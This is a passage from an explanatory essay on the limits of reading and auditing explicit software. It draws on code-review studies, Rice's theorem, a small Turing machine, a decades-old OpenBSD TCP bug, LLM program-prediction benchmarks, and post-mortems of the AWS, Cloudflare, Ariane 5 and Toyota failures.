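| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty synchronisation | 109 | 13 |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 |
| Wrong calculation, such as a buffer's size | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or faulty check of input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
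| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to check that data are authentic | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers catch what they can see in a few lines. The C function `strcpy`, for instance, copies text without checking that there is room for it, and a reviewer can object to the call without knowing the rest of the program. Reviewers tend to miss defects that show up only when the program runs, or that they can recognize only if they know a large part of it. To tell whether a line uses memory the program has already released, a reviewer has to know every other place that might release it.

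Race conditions don't fit this account well, because they involve two operations that may be far apart in the code. Paul and colleagues suggest that Chromium OS developers are good at concurrent programming. Qu found that races in the Linux kernel last an average of 5.1 years, but this doesn't contradict that suggestion, since Qu's data contain only races that got past the reviewers.

The search method probably exaggerates the contrast. The keyword list includes "race", "leak", "overflow" and `strcpy`, but neither "validate" nor "sanitize", so a reviewer who wrote "please validate this value first" might have caught a defect without entering the sample. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their list may miss some reviews and don't expect this to matter, but it would matter if the list missed some types of defect more often than others. Still, the search method is unlikely to explain the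 whole gap, because the 62 missed uses of released resources and the 72 missed input checks were real failures, whatever the reviewers caught elsewhere.

### Which reviews catch defects

Paul and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to see which features of a review were associated with catching a defect. Given one review that caught a defect and one that missed it, the model would rank the successful one higher about 91% of the time.

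The strongest predictor of a missed defect was the number of directories a change touched, with reviewers more likely to miss the defect when there were more directories. This agrees with the table, since reviewers have to think about many parts at once when a change is spread over many directories. Reviewers did much better on changes labelled as bug fixes, where the odds of catching the defect were 4.55 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 82%. They also did better on files they had often reviewed before.

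By contrast, reviewers who had taken part in more reviews across the project were less likely to catch a security defect. Paul and colleagues offer several explanations, including fatigue, less time for each review, and security requiring skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. Another possible explanation is that projects send their hardest changes to their most experienced reviewers, who would then miss more defects even if they were better at finding them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, knowing a particular file seems to help in a way that long practice at reading code does not, and an outside auditor starts with no knowledge of any file.

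The number of reviewers made no measurable difference, but people may invite extra reviewers when a change looks risky, which would hide some of the benefit of adding them.

*Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method on four projects from Qt and OpenStack, which is software for running cloud services. An extended version of the same word list flagged 20,995 of 432,585 review comments. Of those flagged, 614 turned out to identify a security defect, or about one in 700 of all the comments. In Chromium OS, the 516 successes amounted to about one review in 800. Both figures show how rarely reviewers raise security defects, but they aren't detection rates, because nobody knows how many defects there were to find.

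When reviewers do raise a defect, people usually act on it. More than half of the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' sample proposed a specific solution, and developers mostly adopted it. When developers left a defect unfixed, it was usually because they disagreed with the reviewer or thought it not worth fixing yet. A reviewer can only point out a possible defect, and whoever owns the code still has to agree that it is one. That can be hard to settle without a specification, as with Cara and the suspended Ana.

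### Searching for defects that are known to be there

An experiment can measure a true detection rate because the researchers know what the reviewers should have found. In 2013, Anne Edmundson and others hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that some did better partly by reporting more issues overall.

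These reviewers had an easier job than most auditors. The program was small, they were looking only for security problems, and they read all of it rather than just a change. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that a competent person who reads explicit code will see what is wrong with it.

However, what reviewers find depends heavily on what they are looking for. Yu and colleagues describe an experiment by Braz and others in which explicitly telling reviewers to concentrate on security made them much more likely to find a vulnerability. Giving them a security checklist as well brought no further improvement. The reviewers who received no instruction had the same code and could presumably have understood the defect, but they were checking for other things. A large system has thousands of things to check for, and telling reviewers to concentrate on one probably draws their attention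 away from the others.

### A budget for reading a million lines

One pass over a million lines takes 5,000 hours at 200 lines an hour, the pace above which Krutauz and colleagues count a review as rushed. Fagan found that teams became less effective after two hours and advised no more than two two-hour sessions a day. At four hours a day, the pass takes 1,250 working days, or more than five years.

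Fagan's own rates for inspecting systems code were slower still, at 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 in the meeting. At those rates, a thousand lines take each person about 14.7 hours, and a team of four about 59 hours in total. A million lines would take the team 59,000 hours, or roughly 29 person-years, not counting fixes. Fagan reported faster rates for ordinary business programs, about 700 and 540 lines an hour, which would reduce the total to about 13,000 hours. Even at the slower rates, inspection takes far less work than proof. A team of four could inspect the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 kernel in about 510 hours of combined work, roughly an eightieth of the 20 person-years that the proof took.

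Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate by Boehm and Basili that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects. That figure describes the whole review process, so it is generous for a single reader. If each reader did catch 60%, independently of the others, one reader would leave 40% of the defects, two would leave 16%, and three about 6%. If the program started with 5,000 defects, or five per thousand lines, ten readers would leave about half a defect on average. Ten passes would take 50,000 hours, which a large company could easily staff.

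No large codebase has become nearly free of defects this way. The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that readers miss defects independently of one another, because some defects are harder to see than others. Suppose that half of them are easy, so that any reader has a 95% chance of catching each one, and half are hard, with a 25% chance. The average is still 60%, but two readers now miss 0.25% of the easy defects and 56% of the hard ones, or 28% overall instead of 16%. Ten readers miss about 140 of the 5,000 defects, nearly all of them hard.

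In general, if *p* is the chance that a reader catches a particular defect, the share that two readers both miss is the average of (1 − *p*)² over all the defects. That works out as

(1 − average of *p*)² + variance of *p*

The variance measures how much the defects differ in difficulty, so the simple calculation is right only if they are all equally hard to see. In the example, the variance is 0.35², or about 0.12, which is the difference between 16% and 28%. The Chromium OS table suggests that real defects differ widely in difficulty. If practically everyone misses some types, extra readers add almost nothing for those types.

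This calculation still assumes that reviewers miss defects independently of each other. In practice, reviewers on one project have similar training, read the same description of the change, and all take `staff` to mean the staff. A reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved a change may also read it less carefully. As a result, reviewers miss more of the same defects.

The remedy is to use reviewers who approach the code differently. Fagan tried to do this by assigning roles, since a tester and a designer should notice different things. Paul and colleagues recommend fuzzing and static analysis for defects that reviewers tend to miss, such as unchecked input. Auditors should therefore care more about how differently people have read a program than about how many have read it.

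### When AI writes the code

The budget above is for code that doesn't change, but companies now produce code much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

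The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at around half. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month but approved more pull requests without comment. Machine reviewers took on much of the work and covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

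By a rough calculation, at 200 lines an hour, the changes an average developer proposed each month would take colleagues a little under four hours to read in early 2025 and more than 13 hours by April 2026. Over that period, the number of changes rose from 21 to 44 a month, and their median length rose from 35 to 61 lines. Both estimates are probably low, because a few very large changes raise the average size above the median.

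Developers disagree about how to respond. Some regard human review as the bottleneck, while others want a human to stay accountable at every step, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers who have heavy review loads. StrongDM, a company that takes the first view, goes as far as forbidding human review of code in its instructions to AI agents.

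He and colleagues found no sign that quality had suffered. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature. The researchers regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects and do not measure how easy the code will be to maintain. The steepest rise in AI-written changes came after November 2025, so most of those changes were less than six months old when the data ended, and the researchers looked for follow-up fixes only within 14 days. Many of the defects that reviewers used to catch, and many that they never caught, would take longer than that to appear.

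## Whether reading a program lets a person predict it

The defects that Chromium OS reviewers most often missed show up only when the program runs. The reviewers could presumably say what each line did, but predicting what a program will do also requires knowing what its lines do in combination, and there are usually far too many combinations to consider one at a time.

### Counting the paths

Each `if` statement sends a program one way or the other. If their outcomes are independent, each new `if` doubles the number of paths through the program. Ten in a row give 1,024 paths, and thirty give more than a billion. Thirty `if` statements fit on two pages, but a reader who needed one second per path would take 34 years to follow them all. A single `if` inside a loop that runs thirty times can produce as many paths.

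The number of possible inputs multiplies in the same way. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers, a common size in programs, has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

These figures apply only to someone who checks every case separately, which no competent reader does. Some branches exclude each other. The lender's list of 400 rules has at most 401 paths, because the first rule that fits ends the search. Even when branches are independent, one argument can cover every path. If a shop's program can apply thirty separate discounts to a £50 book, and none takes off more than £1, a reader can tell without following any path that the price can't fall below £20.

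Reading a program well therefore means finding beliefs that cover many cases at once, like the invariants in the seL4 proof. A reader may fail to find such a belief, or may hold a false one.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

A general method for finding these beliefs would help, but Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no such method can exist. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*). A semantic property concerns what a program does, regardless of how it is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is undecidable if no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has the property.

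If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever open the laboratory's door, it could also tell whether any given program finishes. For any program P, a programmer could write a new program that runs P with the lock disconnected, then reconnects the lock and opens the door. The new program opens the door if and only if P finishes, so checking the new program would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that used the procedure on itself and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

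The theorem leaves a lot open. People can still prove things about particular programs, as the seL4 team did. A tool can handle every program if it may sometimes answer "don't know", and practical verification tools work this way. An auditor can also refuse any program that doesn't come with a proof, so its authors have to write one that is easy to reason about. (Strictly, the theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. Real computers have a limited amount, but it allows so many states that checking them all is hopeless anyway.)

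### A machine that fits on one line

Programs can resist prediction even when they are tiny. The best examples are Turing machines, a very simple model of a computer. The machine moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step it reads a cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and enters one of a few states, which determines what it does next. The whole program for the machine called Antihydra is:

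```
1RB1RA_0LC1LE_1LD1LC_1LA0LB_1LF1RE_---0RA
```

The six groups describe states A to F. In state A, if the machine reads 0, it writes 1, moves right and enters state B. If it reads 1, it writes 1, moves right and stays in A. The dashes in the last group mean that the machine stops. The question is whether it ever stops if it starts on a tape full of zeros.

Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give an exact description of its behaviour. After 11 steps, everything the machine does amounts to updating two numbers, *a* and *b*, which start at 0 and 4:

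- If *b* is even, *b* becomes 3*b*/2 + 2, and *a* goes up by 2.
- If *b* is odd and *a* is above 0, *b* becomes 3(*b* − 1)/2 + 3, and *a* goes down by 1.
- If *b* is odd and *a* is 0, the machine stops.

So *b* runs through 4, 8, 14, 23, 36, 56, 86, 131, while *a* runs through 0, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11. The machine stops only if the odd values of *b* at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even values were as random as coin flips, *a* would rise by an average of 0.5 per round and would be very unlikely ever to fall back to 0. Almost everyone who studies the machine therefore expects it to run forever, but nobody has proved that it does. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page, with counts from 30 October 2026, still lists it as unresolved, along with hundreds of other six-state machines.

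Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) worked out which five-state Turing machines eventually stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* gives a computer-checked proof for each of the 181,385,789 machines they had to settle. Their programs mostly looked for a simple set of situations that includes every situation the machine reaches, that no step leaves, and in which the machine never stops. This did not work for thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long, although the machine is a table of ten instructions.

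Antihydra is a difficult case for the view that explicit programs are hard to predict only because they are large. An auditor can read all of it in a minute and explain any step it takes, but still can't predict whether it halts. But people found Antihydra and similar machines by searching through millions of candidates, not by writing them to do a job. A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to think it ends, even if the reason is sometimes wrong. The example is more worrying for programs that a machine finds by search, as in Ruthenis's proposal, because no programmer had such a reason.

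### A number below 10 and above 20

The second kind of failure, a false belief, led to a defect that crashed computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes the defect, which one of Anthropic's models found. It was 27 years old and lies in a few subtractions.

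TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, numbers the bytes a computer sends so that the receiver can report which have arrived. The numbers have 32 bits, so they start again at 0 after 4,294,967,295. A program can't tell which of two bytes came first just by checking which number is larger, because a small number may come after a large one. OpenBSD instead checks whether `(int)(a - b) < 0`. It subtracts *b* from *a*, reads the result as a signed integer, and treats *a* as earlier if the result is negative.

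The same method is easier to follow with 8 bits, where the numbers run from 0 to 255 and the computer treats a result from 128 to 255 as −128 to −1. To compare 250 with 5, it calculates 250 − 5 = 245, which it treats as −11. The negative result means that 250 comes first, which is right because the count wraps from 255 to 0 and reaches 5 eleven steps after 250. The method always works when the numbers are less than half the range apart, as they always are in real traffic.

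The kernel keeps a list of holes, which are stretches of data it has sent that the other computer hasn't acknowledged. Suppose the list has one hole, starting at byte 10, and the highest byte acknowledged so far is 20. A new acknowledgement then arrives for a range of bytes. If the range starts at or before 10 and covers the hole, the kernel deletes the hole. If the range starts after 20, there must be a new gap, so the kernel adds a hole and attaches it to the last one on the list. If an acknowledgement met both conditions, the kernel would delete the only hole and then try to attach the new one to nothing, which would crash the machine. This seems impossible, because no number is both at most 10 and more than 20.

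Suppose an attacker sends a range that starts at 138:

```
138 - 10  =  128, which reads as -128, so 138 comes before 10
20 - 138  = -118, which is negative,   so 20 comes before 138
```

The number 138 passes both tests, as do the next ten numbers. It is half the range away from 10, so on a circle it is as far behind 10 as ahead of it.

An attacker could send such a number because the kernel checked that the end of an acknowledged range was valid but did not check the start. Carlini and colleagues say this omission is typically harmless, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10. The comparison was also correct for all the numbers it was meant to handle. Random testing would rarely have found the bug, because with 32-bit numbers and marks ten apart, only 11 of the 4.3 billion possible starts pass both tests, or about one in 390 million.

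The original programmers wrote down part of what they believed. Just before the kernel attaches the new hole, a comment reads "Last hole is p (and it's not NULL)", meaning that the list still has a last hole to attach it to. They did not write down their reason, that no starting point could pass both tests, so a reader had no claim about numbers to check. In 2019, Check Point Research printed the same lines, including the comment, in an advisory about a different defect. OpenBSD (2026) released a fix on 25 March that adds two checks. One rejects ranges that start too early, and the other makes the kernel confirm that the last hole exists.

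Anyone can explain the crash in a few minutes once somebody has the number 138, but it was hard to suspect that such a number might exist.

### Misreading the lines themselves

So far I have assumed that readers understand the individual lines. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*. They collected very small patterns in C that they suspected of misleading people, which they call atoms of confusion. For example, a whole number with a leading zero is in base eight in C, so a program that stores `013` and prints it in base ten prints 11. The researchers asked 73 participants to work out by hand what short snippets would print. Each confusing snippet was paired with a plainer one that did the same thing.

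Participants made significantly more mistakes on the confusing versions. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) describes a second experiment, in which 43 people were given longer programs and again had higher error rates on the confusing ones. In a Java replication with 132 students, seven of the 14 patterns made mistakes 2.7 to 56 times more likely. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) reports that these patterns appear about once every 23 lines in 14 popular C and C++ projects, a rate of more than 43,000 per million lines.

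These results count only slightly against the claim that explicit systems have clear meanings, because the meaning of `013` is fixed, anyone can look it up or run the program, and a project can ban the known patterns. In a follow-up study, *Thinking aloud about confusing code*, programmers talked while they worked. Some got the right answer without understanding the code, and others understood it but got the wrong answer. A correct prediction for one input is therefore weak evidence that a reader will predict the next one correctly.

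### A clear model and a strange apartment

Simple explicit models are, as expected, easier to predict than large programs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people from the general public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that added up weighted features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. The formula had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its answer. Every version gave the same answer for the same apartment.

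People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. The experiment also included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with lower, more typical prices.

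The researchers suspected that the visible weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the last experiment they added a note pointing out that some apartments were unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. Participants who saw the weights had also done better in the third experiment, where everyone made their own estimates before seeing the formula. Telling code reviewers to concentrate on security had a similar effect.

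The participants were not professional auditors, and the evidence that transparency hurts comes from very few apartments. Still, the experiments show that people can be able to calculate a system's output without being able to notice that it is wrong. To notice the error, participants had to know that a third bathroom adds little to the value of a one-bedroom apartment, which they could not learn from the formula.

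### Language models as readers

Language models don't get bored, so they might read programs better than people do. Researchers have begun to measure how well models predict what programs do without running them. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 test cases made from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly programming contest solutions. Each model got the code and an input and had to give the exact output. The researchers then changed only the input so that the program ran longer, and also asked for the values of certain variables partway through that run.

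With extended reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, correctly predicted about 93% of the shorter runs and 77% of the longer ones. It gave the correct values partway through a run in about 65% of cases. All four models that could reason at length did best on shorter runs, worse on longer ones, and worst on values partway through. With reasoning set to its minimum, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score fell from 75% to 25%.

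One group of tests used a real library routine that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. The tests covered 30 networks, with four questions about each. The best model answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, and the other settings answered none. A single routine can't represent all library code, but accuracy on this one was far lower than on contest programs.

It isn't clear what makes a program hard for these models. Chen and colleagues found no consistent link between errors and a standard measure of how much a program branches. They don't attribute the drop in accuracy on longer runs to length alone, because a longer run also changes the path, the values and often the length of the answer.

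Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested whether models that correctly predict one run of a program understand the program. They took 684 short Python functions from a standard test and generated ten new inputs for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right on 99% of the original inputs and 80% of the new ones. It got every input right for only 56% of the functions, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so for 97%. When the researchers replaced the names in the code with irrelevant ones, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to about 76%, and Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. A good enough reader can evidently predict what code does without helpful names, at least in short functions. The models ran at their default settings, so GPT-5.2 might have done better with more time to reason.

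An auditor usually wants a claim about every input, such as that the program always finishes. Sultan and colleagues asked models whether this was true of 2,328 C programs from a competition for verification tools, and GPT-5 was right about nearly all of them. When a program could run forever, the model also had to describe an endless path in a form that a checking tool accepts. It did so for only 41% of the programs it had correctly identified as able to run forever. Its verdicts would help an auditor decide where to look, but most came without proof the auditor could rely on.

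Program length also matters. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tests whether a model can tell if a program violates a stated property. An ordinary model caught 80.8% of the violations in programs of up to 25 lines but only 30.4% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Its accuracy on programs without a violation stayed fairly steady. The model apparently became more likely to report no violation as programs got longer. With extra training, it caught 57.1% of the violations in the longer programs.

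A model working for a real auditor could run the code, which would answer most of Chen and colleagues' questions. But each run shows what happens for only one input, and the OpenBSD defect appeared in about one start in 390 million.

### What modules save

Dividing a program into modules, as Parnas recommended, reduces the number of paths a reader has to check. If thirty independent branches are spread over ten functions, three in each, every function has eight paths, so a reader who takes the functions one at a time has 80 paths to check instead of about a billion. This works only if each function has a summary that the reader can rely on without rereading its code. A sorting function, for example, may contain thousands of paths, but the rest of the program only needs to know that it returns the same items in order.

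In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton calls a model decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive explanation. Well-organised programs are decomposable by design. To predict the whole from the parts, a reader also needs the explanations to be complete. The obvious explanation of the one-line OpenBSD comparison is that it determines which of two numbers comes first, but this omits the condition that they must be less than half the range apart. A reader who looked inside would have found only a correct subtraction. The mistake was in the code that used the comparison without ensuring that the condition held.

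Functions that share data are harder to summarise, because what one of them does depends on what the others did earlier. The laboratory's door has only two operations, signing visitors in and deciding whether to open, but its endless circle arose only after three sign-ins in a particular order. With ten operations, there are a million possible sequences of six operations.

Modules therefore greatly reduce the number of paths when the parts interact only through short, complete summaries. When the parts share data, someone also has to find invariants for that data and check that every operation preserves them. A person can do this for the door's two operations by reading them, but the seL4 team needed a machine to do the checking.

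## Failures between parts, missed beforehand and traced afterwards

Three sign-ins created the circle of hosts that jammed the laboratory's door, and the rules allowed each one. Much larger systems also fail when parts that each work as written combine to do something nobody wrote. Two companies that much of the internet depends on had failures like this in the autumn of 2025. Both published detailed accounts, so we can compare what people might have foreseen from the code with what they could explain afterwards.

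### A check that went out of date

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. Its products include a database called DynamoDB, which programs find through DNS, the internet's directory of names and numeric addresses. DynamoDB's addresses change constantly as machines fail or AWS adds more, so AWS updates the directory automatically.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two components that do this. The Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should share the traffic. The Enactor puts plans into effect. Three copies of it work independently in separate locations, so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

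Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of endpoints (the names under which programs reach the service), retrying whenever another Enactor is working on the same endpoint. Finally, it deletes any plans much older than the one it just applied.

On the night of 19 October 2025, the three rules combined as follows. The letters and plan numbers are invented.

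1. Enactor A picks up plan 100 and checks that it is newer than the last one applied, which it is.
2. A meets unusually long delays and has to retry several endpoints. Meanwhile the Planner writes plans 101 to 140.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 140, applies it quickly to every endpoint, and starts deleting old plans.
4. A reaches DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. Its check is by now far out of date.
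5. B's clean-up comes to plan 100, finds it forty plans old, and deletes it. Every address for the endpoint disappears.

Because the plan in use no longer existed, no Enactor could apply a later one, and people had to repair the records by hand.

Programmers call this pattern "time of check to time of use". A reviewer could have found the problem by asking how long an Enactor might take between its check and its last update. Trying to prove that the plan in use always exists could also have revealed it, because the clean-up rule does not preserve that invariant. But the check was accurate on ordinary days, when an Enactor finished quickly. AWS calls the defect latent and the interaction unlikely, but does not say how old the defect was or whether anyone had reviewed the rules together.

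Engineers traced the trouble to the directory records 50 minutes after it began and had restored them by 2 hours and 37 minutes in. The disruption went on for another twelve hours because other parts of AWS had reacted to the loss of the database.

A program that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and uses DynamoDB to keep the leases current. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When it recovered, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS had no procedure for this situation. Engineers spent almost two hours trying remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

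Newly started servers then came into service before their network settings had arrived. An automatic health check rated them faulty, then healthy, then faulty again, and removed working equipment along with them. Engineers eventually switched off that safeguard. The customer support page also failed. Its designers had set it to skip one subsystem if that subsystem didn't respond, but this time the subsystem returned incorrect responses that locked customers out.

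AWS publishes a summary after every event with broad and significant customer impact, and in July 2026 this one was still the most recent on its list.

### A query that didn't name its database

Cloudflare relays traffic for a large number of websites and filters out attacks on the way. One filter scores each request by how likely it is to come from an automated program, or bot. The machine learning model behind the score needs a file that lists the features it should consider, of which there are about 60. Every five minutes, Cloudflare (2025) explains, a database query generated a fresh copy of the file:

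```
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'
order by name;
```

The query looks up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying its database. This worked while the account that ran it could see only one database. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers began changing the permissions so that accounts could also see a second database, which held the underlying data. It contained a table of the same name, so the query began to return the columns of both tables.

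The program that routes Cloudflare's traffic sets aside memory for at most 200 features. When the longer file arrived, the program correctly detected that it was over the limit and returned an error. The code that received the error called `unwrap()`, which in the programming language Rust stops the program if there is an error. Sites that depended on the filter began to return error pages. An older version of the program did not crash but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away real visitors.

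Engineers had changed only the permissions that day. A reviewer would have seen an improvement, because the change gave accounts accurate information about the tables they could use. To foresee the outage, the reviewer would have had to know about a query that relied on the second database being invisible, a limit in a different program, and an instruction to stop when the limit was exceeded. Cloudflare writes only that people had made the assumption about the database "in the past", and does not discuss code review.

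The first errors appeared at 11:28, and an engineer was investigating four minutes later. The team first suspected an attack. The permissions were changing gradually across the database, so the query produced a good or bad file depending on where it ran, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on equipment independent of the company's own, coincidentally went down at the same time. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the trigger, and at 14:30 they replaced it everywhere with a correct one. Finding the cause took just over two hours, although they could read every line of code involved from the start.

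Even this unusually frank explanation is incomplete. Doubling the usual 60 features gives only 120, so a file over the 200-feature limit must have held more than three times the usual number. Cloudflare says in one place that the file doubled and in another that the rows more than doubled, but does not explain the rest of the increase.

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes. Cloudflare said it traced the outage to an error that had been in the code for many years.

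### Old code on a new rocket

Like Cloudflare's query, some code on the Ariane 5 rocket was correct until its surroundings changed. On its first flight, in June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from the smaller Ariane 4. One instruction converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit form, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed below that limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast. The conversion failed, and the guidance computer and its identical backup both shut down. The main computer then treated their diagnostic data as flight data and steered hard in response.

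The inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, reported about six weeks later. It found that engineers had deliberately left this conversion unprotected to save processing time, because they believed the number could never grow too large. The source code didn't mention this reasoning, so a reader could see the unprotected conversion but not that Ariane 4's flight path had made it safe. When investigators ran the software again with data from the flight, it failed in the same way.

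### Eleven thousand pairs

Ariane's software had to work on one kind of rocket at a time. Most programs have options that let each customer change how the program behaves without editing the code, so the developers never see most of the combinations of options in use.

In October 2026, Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, described how a security team at Anthropic had its Claude model examine 25 open-source projects. They contained more than five million lines of code and over 17,000 options, of which 3,842 affected security, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. That is about 150 security options per project. Each of the 150 can combine with 149 others, and counting every pair once gives

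150 × 149 / 2 = 11,175

In a project with 150 options, an auditor who spent a minute on each pair of options would need 186 hours. Some problems occur only when three options are set in a particular way. There are 551,300 groups of three, which would take more than four years of work to check at the same pace.

Most pairs of options don't interact, but options that look unrelated can still affect each other. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) gives an example that Claude found in four unrelated projects. An administrator can set a server to refuse a certain computer by name. Each connection arrives with only a numeric address, so the server has to look up the matching name. A separate option turns these lookups off. With both set, the server compares the forbidden name with a number, and because the two don't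 match, it lets the computer in.

Claude found 162 such combinations that the programs accepted without an error or warning and whose combined effect was undocumented. In 94 of them, one setting silently disabled a security control. The oldest had been there for 21 years. One option made a server demand a certificate, a digital proof of identity, from everyone who connected. A second was supposed only to postpone that check, but when an administrator used both, the server never checked and accepted anybody.

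If each combination involves two options, the 162 combinations are about one in every 1,700 pairs. This assumes that all the projects have the same number of security options. If some have many more than others, there are more pairs in total, because doubling the number of options roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Anthropic produced the counts with its own model, Claude, although Claude checked its findings by running the programs. Administrators may never have used some of the undocumented combinations.

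Cutting a project's security options from 150 to 75 would leave 2,775 pairs, about a quarter as many, which is a reason to remove options. Rohlf makes a similar case for limiting how much code outsiders can reach, arguing that fixing one vulnerability, even a critical one, reveals nothing about those that remain. The security researcher Halvar Flake told Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, that "attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works."

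### What readable code was worth afterwards

Because these systems were written down, engineers could reproduce the cause of each failure, as the Ariane investigators did with the flight data, and point to the lines responsible, such as a query with no database name or a check made too early. Other people could also use the findings. Anyone who runs a server with rules about computer names can now test it for the fault that Claude found in four projects. AWS switched off its Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had repaired them, because the same race could have happened in any region.

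These considerable advantages support the claim that people can trace what an explicit system did, but they help less with prediction than the published accounts suggest. AWS's account of the race condition covers two components and three rules, and anyone who reads it can see what will go wrong. Before the outage, those rules were a tiny part of an enormous system, and nobody had marked them as the ones to read.

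The code is also not enough by itself to explain a failure. Cloudflare's engineers spent two hours watching the network and trying remedies to work out which of many parts had failed. Once they suspected the file, they could see from the readable code why it had grown. If no record of a failure survives, engineers may never work out which part to examine.

### Two teams and one car

In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars after drivers reported that their cars had sped up on their own. American regulators asked NASA engineers to examine the electronic throttle control system, including its software. The engineers reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous cases, but cautioned that this didn't prove one was impossible.

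Michael Barr, a specialist in the software inside machines, then led a team that studied Toyota's source code for people suing the company. In 2013 he testified in an Oklahoma court about a 2005 Camry that had crashed in 2007, killing a passenger. The car's computer divides its work into tasks, and a few bits of memory determine which tasks run. Barr told the jury that a single corrupted bit could stop the task that calculates how far to open the throttle. A throttle that was open at that moment could stay open, and some of the safety checks would also stop, because they belonged to the same task. Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash. The jury found the company liable and awarded three million dollars, and Toyota settled before the jury decided on further damages.

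The two teams disagreed little about what particular lines of code meant. One difference concerned the hardware. According to Barr, Toyota had told NASA that the car's memory could detect and correct corrupted bits, but his team found that in this model it could not. Reading a program's code can't settle a question like that. Barr's team also spent much longer on the code. The teams had different jobs, too. NASA was looking for a fault that would account for the reported incidents, while Barr's team was working on a civil case, in which a jury has to decide only what probably happened.

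A corrupted bit also leaves no trace once the engine has been restarted. With no record of the steps that led to the crash, nobody could follow them as an auditor can follow the chain from Cara to Ana. Barr could show that the code allowed the car to accelerate this way, but not that the car had done so that day.

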